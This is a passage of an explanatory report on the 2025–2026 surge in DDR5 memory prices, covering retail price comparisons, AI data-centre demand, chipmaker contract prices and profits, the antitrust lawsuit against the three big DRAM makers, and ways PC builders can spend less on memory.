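|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 14 October | Cheapest on sale, brand not named | Varies by state | $449.97 | $450 | Tom's Hardware |
| Germany, 15 October | Patriot Viper Venom | €489 | €411 | $442 | Günsch |
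| United Kingdom, 30 November | Corsair Vengeance, Amazon sale | £439.99 | £367 | $477 | TechRadar |
| Germany, 6 December | Cheapest on Geizhals | About €490 | €412 | $443 | Jakobi |

The kit was a little cheaper in Japan. On 5 December, ASCII.jp's *そろそろ決断のタイミング* (2026) recommended a Corsair 2x16GB DDR5-6000 kit at ¥66,990 in Amazon's Black Friday sale, calling it a bargain by current standards. Before tax that is ¥60,900, or $406 at 150 yen to the dollar and $381 at 160, so the gap depends heavily on the exchange rate. A slower DDR5-5600 kit in the same article cost more, at ¥72,980, which suggests that the Corsair price was well below the usual level. Wccftech's *DDR5 Desktop RAM Prices In Germany And Japan Stagnate* (2026) reported that desktop DDR5 prices in Japan, like those in Germany, had stagnated early in the year.

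British prices varied more than the table shows. A Lexar kit of the same size and speed cost £529.99 on the day Amazon sold the Corsair one for £439.99. Amazon advertised the Corsair kit as reduced from £542.99, so a comparison using that price would have made the United Kingdom look far more expensive.

Comparing percentage rises within each currency avoids currency conversion, but the rises must start from the same date. RAM at the Swiss online shop Digitec Galaxus cost four times as much as a year earlier, according to Reich (2026), *RAM kostet viermal so viel wie vor einem Jahr*, published on 21 October. That is a smaller rise than the German figures show, but prices had already begun to rise by October 2025. Measured from that month, 3DCenter's index had risen 4.6-fold by September 2026, much closer to the Swiss result. Exchange rates can still affect these comparisons, because imported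 memory becomes more expensive when a currency weakens against the dollar.

### How far does the $450 listing represent the market?

The listing is a good measure of how much the price of 32GB DDR5 kits has risen. It is five times the July 2025 sale price, and the five German kits rose by a similar amount, to 5.2 times their earlier price. German prices before tax were also within a few per cent of the listing at Jakobi's exchange rate. An unusual price at one US shop would not have matched prices in another country so closely.

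The cheapest kit's price is a weaker guide to what people paid. The five German kits cost on average 12% more than the cheapest of them. If American prices had the same spread, the average kit would have cost about $504 when the cheapest cost $450. Best Buy's price for a Corsair Vengeance RGB kit that week was $510.

The lowest price may also have understated how fast prices rose over the summer. 3DCenter's index rose 30% between June and September, while the cheapest US price for DDR5-6000 rose 14% between 3 June and 21 September. Part of the difference may come from the larger kits in the German basket.

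The listing is much less representative of memory other than DDR5. The DDR4 kit in ComputerBase's sample had roughly tripled in price by September, not quintupled. Even the German samples may exaggerate the rise across all sales, since hardware enthusiasts chose the products. For example, ComputerBase found hard drives 146% more expensive in mid-October than 13 months earlier. Germany's statistics office recorded a rise of only 40.8% for hard drives in the year to October, according to Lebanon24's *ارتفاع ملحوظ في أسعار الأجهزة الإلكترونية*.

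## How did demand from AI data centres raise the price of a desktop memory kit?

AI data centres buy HBM and server modules, not desktop kits, but chipmakers produce the chips for all three on the same lines, and data centres will pay more. From late 2025 chipmakers moved production towards the data centre products. PC makers and module makers got less memory and paid several times as much for it, and kits in shops became more expensive. The evidence for most of this is good. The link between chip prices and shop prices is harder to explain, because by early 2026 the chips in a kit cost more at contract prices than the finished kit did in a shop.

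### What AI servers need

An AI server uses two kinds of DRAM. HBM supplies data to the AI processors, which are usually graphics processors (GPUs). Server modules, or RDIMMs, plug into the main board and supply data to the ordinary processors (CPUs), much as a desktop kit does in a PC.

Demand for HBM grew partly because each AI chip now carries more of it. The amount on chips that cloud companies design for themselves is rising from 96GB or 192GB to 216GB or 288GB in 2026, according to TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026). TrendForce is a Taiwanese market research firm, and most reporting on memory prices relies on its surveys.

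Demand for server modules rose sharply in late 2025. By then cloud companies were spending more on inference (running finished AI models for users) as well as on training new models. Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* reports that they therefore bought general-purpose servers alongside specialised AI machines, and ordered server modules in many sizes. AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, also give CPUs more work. Servers used to have about one CPU for every four GPUs, but TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* describes a shift towards equal numbers, which means more ordinary DDR5 for each AI processor.

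### Competition for the same wafers

Chipmakers build DRAM on wafers, thin discs of silicon that they then cut into chips. A wafer used for HBM produces no DDR5. The two types of memory compete for the same production capacity, according to TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025).

HBM also yields less memory per wafer. TrendForce estimates that at the end of 2025 it took up about 18% of the three big chipmakers' DRAM wafers but supplied only about 8% of all DRAM, measured in bits. By those figures, a wafer of HBM held roughly 40% as much memory as a wafer of other DRAM (8/18 divided by 92/82), so each extra gigabyte of HBM displaces roughly two and a half gigabytes of other DRAM.

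The growth of HBM in 2026 still looks too small to explain the shortage by itself. TrendForce expects HBM's share of wafers to reach 22% by the end of the year. If the total number of wafers stayed the same, that increase would leave about 5% fewer for all other memory.

Server modules put more pressure on desktop memory because they became more profitable to make than HBM. In the second quarter of 2025, HBM3e, the main type of HBM at the time, still cost more than four times as much as DDR5. But chipmakers agree HBM prices once a year, while ordinary DRAM prices change every quarter and were climbing fast. By the first quarter of 2026, a wafer of DDR5 for 64GB server modules brought in more revenue and more profit than a wafer of HBM. TechInsights found HBM selling at nearly the same price as conventional DRAM, although HBM costs about three times as much to make. From then on, chipmakers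 had good reason to make DDR5 for servers rather than desktops.

Gerry Chen, chief executive of the module maker Team Group, estimates that AI data centres, business servers and other high-performance computing together use about 70% of all DRAM output. He gave the estimate at a results meeting on 2 November, which the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *十銓前三季EPS衝90.95元 執行長看記憶體缺貨恐延續至2028年*. He gave no breakdown, and not all of those servers run AI.

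### Why PC buyers came last

Cloud companies could outbid other memory buyers. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that their capital spending will rise 98% in 2026 and that 47% of it will go on DRAM and flash storage chips. A company short of memory cannot finish servers for which it has already bought expensive AI processors, so it has a strong reason to accept a higher price. Other buyers then had to pay more too to keep their share. Evertiq (2026) described this in June and added that chipmakers were giving new supply first to large modules for AI servers, which left little for makers of PCs and phones.

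TrendForce's *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications, Driving Across-the-Board Price Increases in 1Q26* (2026) reported on 5 January that chipmakers had cut supply to both PC makers and module makers. Some PC makers could not get enough chips and bought finished modules instead, at higher prices. This put them in competition with shoppers for the module makers' output, and TrendForce expected branded modules to become more expensive as a result. A month later, TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) reported that even the largest PC makers, which had guaranteed allocations, were running down their stocks.

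PC memory prices kept rising even when demand for PCs was weak, because chipmakers were also cutting supply. The Chinese financial news service 财联社 reported in *10月DRAM价格再创新高，机构：四季度涨价态势延续* (2026) that some suppliers asked for increases of 15% to 20% in the fourth-quarter talks, but that customers' resistance delayed large orders.

### The end of Crucial

Micron made the same choice when it closed Crucial, which, unlike Corsair or Team Group, belonged to a firm that made its own chips. Micron (2025) announced on 3 December 2025 that it would leave the consumer business after 29 years, shipping Crucial products to shops until February 2026 and honouring warranties after that. Sumit Sadana, Micron's chief business officer, blamed surging demand from AI data centres and said the company wanted to improve supply for its "larger, strategic customers in faster-growing segments".

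TrendForce put Micron's share of worldwide DRAM revenue in that quarter at 22.4%. Micron didn't say how much of its memory had gone into Crucial kits, so the effect on the supply to shoppers is hard to measure. Micron kept making DRAM, and memory that might have gone into a $90 kit could now go to a data-centre customer.

Günsch still found the Crucial Pro Overclocking kit on sale in Germany in mid-October 2026, eight months after the planned end of shipments. It cost nearly six times as much as in September 2025. Sellers charged the going price for their remaining stock, regardless of its original cost.

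### What chipmakers charged

TrendForce forecasts contract prices each quarter and often revises its forecasts. The figures below are for conventional DRAM, meaning all DRAM except HBM. The first is a reported result and the rest are forecasts. For the last quarter of 2025, TrendForce first forecast a rise of 8% to 13%, then raised the forecast to 18% to 23% in late October. The actual rise was 45% to 50%. The second-quarter forecast comes from TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026), the third-quarter one from its *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026), and the fourth-quarter one from a release summarised in Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026).

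| Quarter | First forecast | Latest figure | Status of latest figure | Price compared with 3Q 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4Q 2025 | +8–13% | +45–50% | Reported result | about 1.5 times |
| 1Q 2026 | +55–60% | +90–95% | Forecast, 2 February | 2.8–2.9 times |
| 2Q 2026 | +58–63% | +58–63% | Forecast, 31 March | 4.4–4.8 times |
| 3Q 2026 | +13–18% | +13–18% | Estimate, early October | 4.9–5.6 times |
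| 4Q 2026 | +10–15% | +10–15% | Forecast, 1 December | 5.4–6.5 times |

The last column multiplies the quarterly changes together, so any error in a forecast carries into later quarters. By the third quarter of 2026, contract prices were about five times their level a year earlier, and the retail price of a 32GB kit had risen by a similar factor. PC memory prices may have risen slightly more than the average. TrendForce expected them to more than double in the first quarter of 2026 and to rise 13% to 18% in the fourth.

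Prices rose more slowly in the second half of 2026 for two reasons. PC and phone makers were close to the most they could afford, TrendForce wrote in July, and many cloud companies had signed long-term agreements that cap the price. By 1 December, these caps covered nearly half of all purchases, the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*.

#### A second, higher set of figures

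Some reports cite TrendForce for much larger price rises in 2026: about 80% in the second quarter, 40% in the third and 20% in the fourth. Compounded, these rises triple the price in nine months, while the figures in the table roughly double it. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) published the higher figures on 21 October and wrote that TrendForce was citing other reports. Freedom Bunker's *Hawks Flying In Formation* (2026), a repost from the financial blog ZeroHedge, gives both sets and traces the lower one, which is split into PC and server memory, to a price tracker from the bank Goldman Sachs.

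The two figures may cover different deals. TrendForce expected that from the third quarter, price increases for server memory would fall mainly on buyers without long-term agreements and on extra memory sold outside those agreements. A survey of new deals would then show a faster rise than an average of all deliveries. For example, if half of all purchases stayed at the old price and the other half rose 40%, the average would rise 20%. This explanation is a guess, as neither IT之家 nor ZeroHedge offers it. Including HBM in the average does not explain the difference, because it lowered TrendForce's third-quarter figure to between 8% and 13%.

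Chipmakers' revenue fits the lower series better. TrendForce's totals imply that worldwide DRAM revenue grew about 60% in the second quarter of 2026, and the firm reported growth of 24.5% in the third. This evidence is not decisive, because revenue can rise much less than contract prices, as it did at the end of 2025, when revenue rose 29.4% and contract prices rose 45% to 50%. The lower series is still safer to use, because it appears in TrendForce's own releases and the firm repeated its fourth-quarter forecast in December.

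#### Spot prices

The spot price rose earlier and more sharply. In autumn 2025, traders at times paid nearly double the contract price for a DDR5 chip, according to Hardwareluxx's *Bald kann man Speicher vielleicht gar nicht mehr kaufen* (2026). Contract prices then rose closer to spot prices, and the German hardware site's latest figure for the gap is about 17%. Chen described a wider gap of 30% to 50% for some server memory, and said that buyers who paid the higher price might still not get extra supply.

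### Why do the chips seem to cost more than the kit?

A 32GB kit normally holds sixteen 16-gigabit (2GB) chips, eight on each module. Sixteen times the contract price of one chip should therefore be the kit's minimum cost, before circuit boards, assembly and profit. Hardwareluxx took its chip prices from TrendForce.

| Date | Contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip | Sixteen chips | A low retail price for a 32GB DDR5-6000 kit |
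|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $4–6 | $64–96 | $90 (Amazon sale, July) |
| January 2026 | about $30 | about $480 | $325.99 (B&H Photo, early February) |
| June 2026 | about $41 | about $656 | $374.97 (Silicon Power, with promo code) |
| October 2026 | about $40–48, estimated | about $640–775 | $449.97 (Warwick's kit) |

The calculation works for 2025, when chips made up most of a kit's price, but fails from January 2026. In June, a finished kit sold for 57% of what its chips would have cost at the contract price.

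The October row is an estimate, because 财联社's chip price for that month was for DDR4. Adding TrendForce's third-quarter rise of 13% to 18% to the June price gives $46 to $48. Hardwareluxx's latest spot price, about $47, suggests a contract price nearer $40 after subtracting the 17% difference between spot and contract prices. Even at $40, the chips would cost about $190 more than Warwick's kit.

Neither TrendForce's releases nor the Hardwareluxx article explains the gap. The best clue is in Team Group's accounts, which show that module makers cannot have been paying the full contract price for the chips in the kits they sold.

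#### What Team Group's margin reveals

Team Group's gross margin, the share of sales revenue left after the direct cost of the goods, was 13.28% in the third quarter of 2025 (魏, *十銓Q4獲利隨記憶體續漲再向上 供不應求到明年*). It rose to 38.01% in the first quarter of 2026 and 49.27% in the third (聯合新聞網, *十銓新廠明年第2季投產 產能估增五成*, 2026). Goods that the company sold for $100 in the third quarter of 2026 therefore had a direct cost of about $51.

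That figure covers everything Team Group sells, and businesses accounted for 64.6% of its sales in the first nine months of the year. But profits on those sales could hardly have hidden large losses on desktop kits. If the company had paid $656 for the chips in each $450 kit, and lost money at the same rate on everything it sold to consumers, it would have needed a margin of about 93% on its business sales to reach its nine-month average of 43.62%. Team Group must therefore have obtained many of its chips for much less than $41 each.

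There are several ways it could have done so, and each has a difficulty.

The simplest explanation is older stock. Chips bought before September 2025 had cost about $5, and that autumn the company began to ration its inventory so that important customers would not run out. Those chips would have had to last for a year, but the company probably sold fewer kits, which could have made its stock last longer than usual.

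Chipmakers may also have charged module makers less than the published price. TrendForce reported in July that chipmakers were still delivering the amounts they had agreed with PC and module makers for 2026. These deliveries help explain why kits remained on sale at all, but they don't show that the agreements fixed a low price.

Module makers can also use cheaper grades of chip, such as chips that meet a lower specification or that the buyer has to test. None of these reports gives a price for them, so it is unknown how much of the gap they account for.

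The published chip price of $41 may be unusually high. If the price of a $6 chip had risen in line with TrendForce's average for conventional DRAM since the third quarter of 2025, it would have reached $26 to $29 by the second quarter of 2026. Sixteen chips would then have cost about $420 to $460, still more than the June kit but much closer to its price. Either PC chip prices rose far more than the average, or the $41 figure reflects only some of the deals.

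Weak demand probably explains why a seller with cheap chips would charge $375 for a kit when replacing the chips would cost $656. In April, TweakTown's *DRAM prices to increase by up to 63% in Q2* noted that DDR5 prices had recently fallen because people were buying less, even as contract prices continued to rise. Home PC builders will refuse a price that a cloud company can afford. Kits can stay below replacement cost only while module makers have cheaper chips to use, so retail prices could keep rising for some time after contract prices level off.

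### Module makers turned to business customers

A module maker that can't charge home users the full price can sell to businesses instead. Business customers provided 24.6% of Team Group's sales in the first nine months of 2025 and 64.6% a year later.

Its total sales almost doubled over the same period, from NT$14.1 billion to NT$26.8 billion (New Taiwan dollars). Excluding the business share, sales fell about 11%, from about NT$10.6 billion in 2025 to NT$9.5 billion in 2026. Because memory cost several times as much in 2026, the number of products sold outside the business share must have fallen much further. One company cannot represent the whole trade, but this suggests that home users lost supply first when chipmakers favoured servers and again when a module maker favoured businesses.

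### Who profits?

Chipmakers have gained the most. Worldwide DRAM revenue rose 4.7-fold, from $41.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $192.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Contract prices for conventional DRAM rose about fivefold over that year, so higher prices account for nearly all of the increase.

| Company | DRAM revenue, 3Q 2025 | DRAM revenue, 3Q 2026 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
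| Samsung | $13.5 billion | $72.8 billion | 5.4 |
| SK hynix | $13.8 billion | $55.3 billion | 4.0 |
| Micron | $10.7 billion | $39.8 billion | 3.7 |

TechInsights expects the three companies to have about $300 billion of cash left from DRAM in 2026 after running costs and investment. That would be about 65% more than their total for the previous decade.

Module makers' profits have risen too. Team Group's third-quarter net profit was NT$3.6 billion, up from NT$200 million a year earlier. If a $90 kit earned the company's 2025 gross margin and a $450 kit earned its 2026 margin, the cost of goods would rise from $78 to $228 and gross profit from $12 to $222, ignoring the shop's share. The module maker's profit would then account for more than half of the $360 increase. This probably overstates the profit on desktop kits, because the company's average margin includes business sales that may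 earn more. Part of the profit is also a one-off gain on chips bought before prices rose, and the company must spend more to replace them.

Shops' part in the price rise is harder to judge because they rarely publish what they earn on a single type of product. Large retail mark-ups are probably not the main cause, though, because contract prices rose as much as retail prices, and the promo codes and short sales of 2026 suggest that shops were still competing on price.

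Stockpiling has made the shortage worse. In January TrendForce reported that American cloud companies had been bringing orders forward since late 2025. Later in the year it found that even buyers with enough server memory for the rest of 2026 had reason to stockpile, because they expected a tight market in 2027. PC makers also kept buying in the fourth quarter although their own sales were suffering. Buying early makes sense for each company, but when they all do it, the shortage they expect arrives sooner. This extra demand can fall quickly if buyers decide they have enough.

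Warnings of scarcity add to that pressure, and many come from companies that benefit from it. Chen presented record profits at the same meeting where he told investors that money might soon not be enough to get memory. He may still be right, because higher contract prices and PC makers' falling inventories also suggest scarcity, and some of that evidence comes from buyers.

### The lawsuit against the chipmakers

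On 25 June 2026, 17 consumers from five US states sued Samsung, SK hynix and Micron in a federal court in California, alleging that the companies created the shortage by agreeing to restrict supply. Such an agreement would break Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels. The plaintiffs want to represent everyone who bought a device with conventional DRAM in it.

According to LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit* (2026), the complaint alleges that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron all cut production between late 2022 and April 2023, shifted capacity to HBM, and announced within one quarter of 2025 that they would wind down mainstream DDR4. None of them then expanded conventional capacity much, despite record prices. The complaint also cites the closure of Crucial and the nearly identical questions that all three allegedly began asking in January 2026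 to vet customers. LitNews puts the alleged price rise at 697% over 18 months, while Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron sued over alleged DRAM price fixing* puts it at roughly 700% over four years.

The companies reply that each was pursuing its own profit in a market with few suppliers, where all face the same pressures. They called the price-fixing suit a "repackaged version" of an earlier one (Varona, 2026, *Samsung, Other Chipmakers Want Price-Fixing Suit Tossed*). The earlier suit concerned supply cuts between 2016 and 2018, and an appeals court upheld its dismissal in 2022.

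On 14 November Judge Noël Wise refused to dismiss the new case. At this stage a judge must assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decide only whether they make an agreement plausible, so the order is not a finding of guilt. Because US law allows competitors to watch and copy one another, the plaintiffs had to point to conduct that would make little sense for a company unless it knew its rivals would do the same.

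LitNews reports that Wise found such conduct in the failure to expand, the long-term contracts for HBM, the closure of Crucial and the abrupt exit from DDR4. She gave particular weight to the vetting questions, which appeared years into the AI boom, though the companies had offered AI demand as the innocent explanation for everything. She agreed with the companies that the shift to HBM is not proof by itself, because HBM was more profitable when the shift began. She gave no weight to the companies' public statements to investors or their meetings at trade conferences.

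The price record supports some of these allegations better than others. The contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip stayed between $4 and $6 for two and a half years, until summer 2025. If the production cuts of 2022 and 2023 raised that price, the effect was much smaller than the present surge. Prices began to rise sharply in September 2025, as cloud companies began to order more, so AI demand explains the timing much better than the cuts do.

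The failure to expand is a stronger point, because new supply would have limited the price rise. Freedom Bunker raises the question of why no company started building in 2024. One answer is that DDR5 prices were flat then, so companies had little reason to build. A new factory takes years, so a company that reacted to the prices of autumn 2025 could not have added supply by October 2026. But the plaintiffs also allege that Samsung and Micron delayed or halted plants they had already planned, and only the companies' internal documents can show why.

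It is also unclear how much memory chipmakers are now holding back. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reported on 27 October that they were restricting shipments and that industry sources expected the leading manufacturers' supply to shrink by 30% to 50% over the next two to three quarters. Five weeks later, TrendForce reported that total shipments were still growing as manufacturers added capacity and moved to newer production methods. Both reports could be true if Han's sources meant the memory left for buyers without long-term agreements.

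AI demand and collusion could both explain the shortage. A surge in orders could have started it, and an agreement not to expand could have deepened it. The companies have until 7 December to answer the complaint, and the court will hold its first case management conference on 12 January 2027.

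## What does the price do to the cost of building a PC, and what can a builder do about it?

A mid-range gaming PC with 32GB of DDR5-6000 cost about $1,370 to build in autumn 2025 and about $2,170 in October 2026. Memory's share of the total rose from 7% to 21%. The graphics card accounted for slightly more of the increase than memory did, so a builder who cuts back only on memory can recover less than half of it. Buying 16GB instead of 32GB saves more than $200, the most of any way to spend less on new DDR5. People who already own a DDR4 machine can avoid buying memory by keeping their modules and changing only the processor.

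### One build at two dates

The example uses the parts from a roughly $1,700 build in Tom's Hardware's *Best PC builds for gaming 2026* (2026). The site leaves memory out of its totals because bundles can make it much cheaper, so the table adds Warwick's $449.97 kit, rounded to $450. The processor, motherboard, case, power supply and cooler have the same price in both columns, so the columns differ only in the three parts whose prices changed most.

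| Part | Autumn 2025 | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor (AMD Ryzen 7 7800X3D) | $348 | $348 | – |
| Motherboard | $209 | $209 | – |
| Case, power supply and cooler | $219 | $219 | – |
| Graphics card (Nvidia RTX 5060 Ti 16GB) | $430 | $794 | +$364 |
| 1TB solid-state drive (SSD) | $65 | $150 | +$85 |
| 32GB DDR5-6000 kit | $100 | $450 | +$350 |
| **Total** | **$1,371** | **$2,170** | **+$799** |

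The second column should be close to October prices, because Tom's Hardware priced these parts in late November and noted that the graphics card had gone up by only $5 since October. The first column relies more on estimates. An ordinary kit cost $100 to $200 in October 2025, and the table uses the bottom of that range. The $430 for the graphics card is its list price. Most current cards sold for around list price late that year, according to PC Gamer's *PC gaming has a pricing problem*, and the PC-building site TBG (2025) found a comparable AMD card for under $400 in October.

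The SSD price is the roughest estimate. Vecellio del Monego's *Ein Jahr Speicherkrise* reports that SSDs and hard drives were both about 130% more expensive in September 2026 than a year earlier, based on ComputerBase's price checks in Germany. Dividing $150 by 2.3 gives a year-earlier price of about $65. Autumn 2025 is a fair baseline for storage because the average price of a 2TB SSD had risen only slightly in the previous 18 months, according to SlashGear's *AI Is Making These Common PC Upgrades Painfully Expensive* (2025).

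Memory accounts for 44% of the $799 increase. If the graphics card and SSD had stayed at their 2025 prices, the build would have cost about $1,720, or 26% more than before. For a builder who would have paid $200 for the kit in October 2025, memory was 14% of the original total and accounts for 36% of the increase. Memory's share also depends on which kit the builder chooses in 2026. The average 32GB DDR5-6000 kit on PCPartPicker cost $572 in August, up from $108 a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory prices climb 500% in 12 months*. At $572, memory would be a quarter of the October total.

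Earlier in the year, memory had been the main problem. Clayton (2026), writing for the hardware review site Gamers Nexus, put together a $1,491 gaming PC in February and estimated that the same parts would cost about $1,200 "in more sane times". The build's 32GB Crucial kit cost about $326 that month. That is about $226 more than a $100 kit, or over three-quarters of the roughly $290 in extra cost.

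Graphics card prices have since risen faster than memory prices. *Best PC Parts Deals And Gaming Builds Of July 2026* (Castellanos, 2026) lists AMD's Radeon RX 9070 XT at $689. By late November the card cost about $1,000, a rise of 45%. Over the same months, the cheapest DDR5-6000 kit rose 5%, from about $399 to $420.

Some of that is a memory cost too, because graphics cards carry their own DRAM. The 8GB and 16GB versions of the RTX 5060 Ti differ only in the amount of memory, and their list prices are $50 apart. In its October 2026 builds, Tom's Hardware priced them at $499 and $794, which is $295 apart. If memory costs caused the whole $245 increase in that gap, the DRAM in the kit and on the card would together explain about three-quarters of the build's price increase. Shops may also be charging extra for the 16GB version because it is scarce, so this is an upper estimate.

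### Slower memory

On 14 October Corsair's DDR5-4800 kit cost $51 less than the cheapest DDR5-6000 kit, a saving of about 2% on the example build. The gap between typical kits was wider. In August the PCPartPicker average was $425 for DDR5-4800 and $572 for DDR5-6000. A builder who insists on a particular brand or on lighting may therefore save more by choosing a slower kit than one who would otherwise buy the cheapest DDR5-6000 kit.

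The performance lost by using slower memory depends mostly on the processor, and is smallest on AMD's large-cache X3D models. In January 2026 Hardwareluxx's *Nachgeforscht* compared how much various AMD processors gained from DDR5-6000 with a CAS latency of 30 (CL30) over slower CL40 memory, which was DDR5-5200 for the Ryzen 7000 models and DDR5-5600 for the Ryzen 9000 models.

| X3D processor | Gain from faster memory | Similar processor without the extra cache | Gain from faster memory |
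|---|---|---|---|
| Ryzen 7 7800X3D | 1.5% | Ryzen 7 7700X | 8.8% |
| Ryzen 7 9800X3D | 0.8% | Ryzen 7 9700X | 2.4% |
| Ryzen 9 9950X3D | 2.6% | Ryzen 9 9950X | 5.4% |

A DDR5-4800 kit would do a little worse than the slower settings in this comparison. But the cheapest DDR5-6000 kits have a CAS latency of 36 or 38 and would also do worse than the CL30 kit, so the real difference between cheap kits at the two speeds is probably similar to the one measured here. A newer TechPowerUp test tried the 9800X3D with eight memory configurations and found that games ran only 2% faster with DDR5-8000 than with DDR5-4800, according to TweakTown's *Tests show Ryzen 7 9800X3D gains only 2% more performance in games* (2026).

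Even without the extra cache, many games run about as fast on slower memory. PC Gamer's *RAMpocalypse be damned, I've tested a range of games* reports a test of seven games on a Ryzen 9 9900X, with the same modules running first at 6000 MT/s and then at 4800. The three games in which the tester expected no effect averaged 112, 99 and 92 frames per second at 1080p with the faster setting, and 114, 99 and 89 with the slower one. These differences are small and go in both directions, so they are probably chance. Across all seven games, the tester concluded that slow DDR5 mostly did not spoil the experience.

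The test used an RTX 5090, Nvidia's fastest consumer card, so the processor and memory limit the frame rate more often than they would with a slower card. A mid-range card like the one in the example build usually limits the frame rate, so memory speed matters less.

AMD has used these results in its marketing, claiming a difference of only 1% between DDR5-4800 and DDR5-5600 on its Ryzen 7 9850X3D, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Hardwareluxx found this hard to reconcile with AMD's earlier promotion of low-latency DDR5-6000. It also found that the slower memory was more expensive in Germany at the time, with DDR5-4800 kits starting at €390 and DDR5-6000 kits at €360. By October 2026 slower memory was $51 cheaper in the United States, a reasonable saving for a loss of 1% or 2% on the 7800X3D in the example build.

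### 16GB instead of 32GB

Buying half as much memory saves far more. In late November Tom's Hardware chose a 16GB DDR5-6000 kit at $251 for its $1,200 build and a 32GB kit at $475 for its $1,700 build. The smaller kit saves $224 but costs slightly more per gigabyte. On 29 November Engadget's *Is it cheaper to build or buy a gaming PC?* also found little on Amazon below $250 for 16GB.

Opinions differ on whether 16GB is enough. In June 2026, PC Gamer's *Best gaming PC builds* considered 16GB sufficient for a gaming PC but 32GB ideal. Tom's Hardware calls 32GB optimal and warns that owners of its cheapest build, which has 16GB, may need to close other programs before starting a demanding game. Clayton gives similar advice to people on a tight budget.

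A game that runs out of RAM has to fetch data from the much slower drive, which causes stutter. This stutter may not show up in average frame rates, so testers also report the "1% low", which reflects the slowest 1% of frames. In one PC Gamer test, the 1% low in *Hogwarts Legacy* fell by 26% with a single 16GB module but by only 6% with a single 32GB module. Both setups used one memory channel, so most of the larger drop came from the lack of memory. Other games in the test needed less memory and showed no such penalty.

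### One module instead of two

One 16GB module costs about the same as two 8GB modules, as TweakTown noted when it covered a ComputerBase test in the summer. The advantage of the single module is that the builder can add a second one when prices fall, which gives 32GB on two channels. Someone who starts with two 8GB modules has to replace them or use four slots to reach 32GB, and DDR5 often has to run more slowly with four modules.

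Until the builder adds a second stick, the PC has half the memory bandwidth. In July, Tom's Hardware's *Single-DIMM DDR5 gaming works better than you probably think* reported performance losses of around 8% to 10% in games for most processors tested. Digital Citizen's *One DDR5 Stick Can Deliver Better Gaming Performance Than Expected* lists average losses of 10.9% on AMD's Ryzen 5 7600X, 8.7% and 8.3% on two Intel processors, and 2.8% on AMD's 9800X3D. The worst result it quotes is in *Doom: The Dark Ages*, where the 7600X lost 17.3% and the 9800X3D lost 4.2%.

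Some games slow down much more. TechSpot saw *Marvel Rivals* fall from 195 to 129 frames per second at 1080p, a loss of 34%. The game was still very playable, and TechSpot expects a far smaller effect at higher resolutions or with a slower graphics card. Hardwareluxx tried one module with the 9850X3D and found no slowdown in rendering and losses in the low single digits in most games, with the largest in *Anno 1800*.

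ComputerBase tested single memory modules on several recent AMD and Intel processors. In July 2026, its editor Rißka compared AMD's Ryzen 7 7700X3D with one DDR5 module to the older Ryzen 7 5800X3D with two DDR4 modules in *AM4 oder AM5?*. The newer processor was clearly faster even with only one module, and Rißka concluded that one DDR5 module will do if necessary.

The main risk of buying one module now is that a second one bought a year later may contain different chips, even if it has the same product name. Manufacturers test the modules in a kit together, but Tom's Hardware warns that a pair bought separately may have compatibility problems. The two modules might run only at a lower speed, or fail to start with the fast profile switched on. Buying a single module therefore suits someone who has an X3D processor and is prepared to change a few settings.

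### Going back to DDR4

DDR4 is cheaper: at about $300 in mid-October, a typical 32GB kit cost at least $100 less than even slow DDR5.

For a new PC, much of this saving disappears into other parts. AMD's older AM4 motherboards take DDR4 and its current AM5 boards take DDR5. Rißka compared the cheapest suitable parts for each in Germany in July:

| Part | AM4 with DDR4 | AM5 with DDR5 |
|---|---|---|
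| Motherboard | €60 | €80 |
| Eight-core X3D processor | €360 (5800X3D) | €280 (7800X3D) |
| Extra cost of 32GB of memory | – | €170 |
| **Difference in total** | – | **€110 more** |

The newer processor was €80 cheaper than the old one, which offset nearly half of the extra cost of DDR5. With 16GB the totals were closer still. The AM5 system cost either the same or €60 more, depending on which of Rißka's two figures for the price gap between 16GB kits is used, €60 or about €120. The AM5 PC was also clearly faster and can take newer processors later. Rißka firmly advised against choosing AM4 for a new gaming PC.

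Some recent Intel processors allow a cleaner test of the memory itself because they work with either DDR4 or DDR5, depending on the motherboard. On those processors, gaming performance was 14% lower with DDR4 than with DDR5 on average, and up to 25% lower in some games, according to Tom's Hardware's *Re-examining the DDR4 gaming gap with Intel’s LGA 1700 CPUs in mid-2026* (2026).

DDR4 is also losing its price advantage. DDR4 chip prices rose 24% over the three months to October, compared with 20% for DDR5, according to Barclays figures cited by Mein-MMO (2026). The difference is small, but it means a builder who chooses DDR4 now gets an older platform and no protection from further price increases.

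### Why AMD and Intel are keeping old processors alive

People who already have DDR4 can keep their memory and put a faster processor in the same motherboard. AMD announced in early June 2026 that it would bring back the 5800X3D, the fastest gaming processor ever made for AM4. Rißka calls this fairly unusual, since two newer generations of X3D processor already exist for AM5.

At the prices in Rißka's table, upgrading on the older platform cost €360. A motherboard and a 7800X3D for a move to AM5 cost the same, but the move also required a DDR5 kit. The Crucial kit that Günsch tracks cost €400 in mid-August, bringing the total to about €760, less whatever the owner could get for the old parts. In this case, the saving is large enough to make the older platform worthwhile.

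AMD announced the 7700X3D in the same week, for people who do want DDR5. X3D processors lose little performance with slow memory or a single module, so a cheaper X3D processor makes it easier to accept either way of saving on memory. In July, however, the existing 7800X3D cost less than the 7700X3D in Germany.

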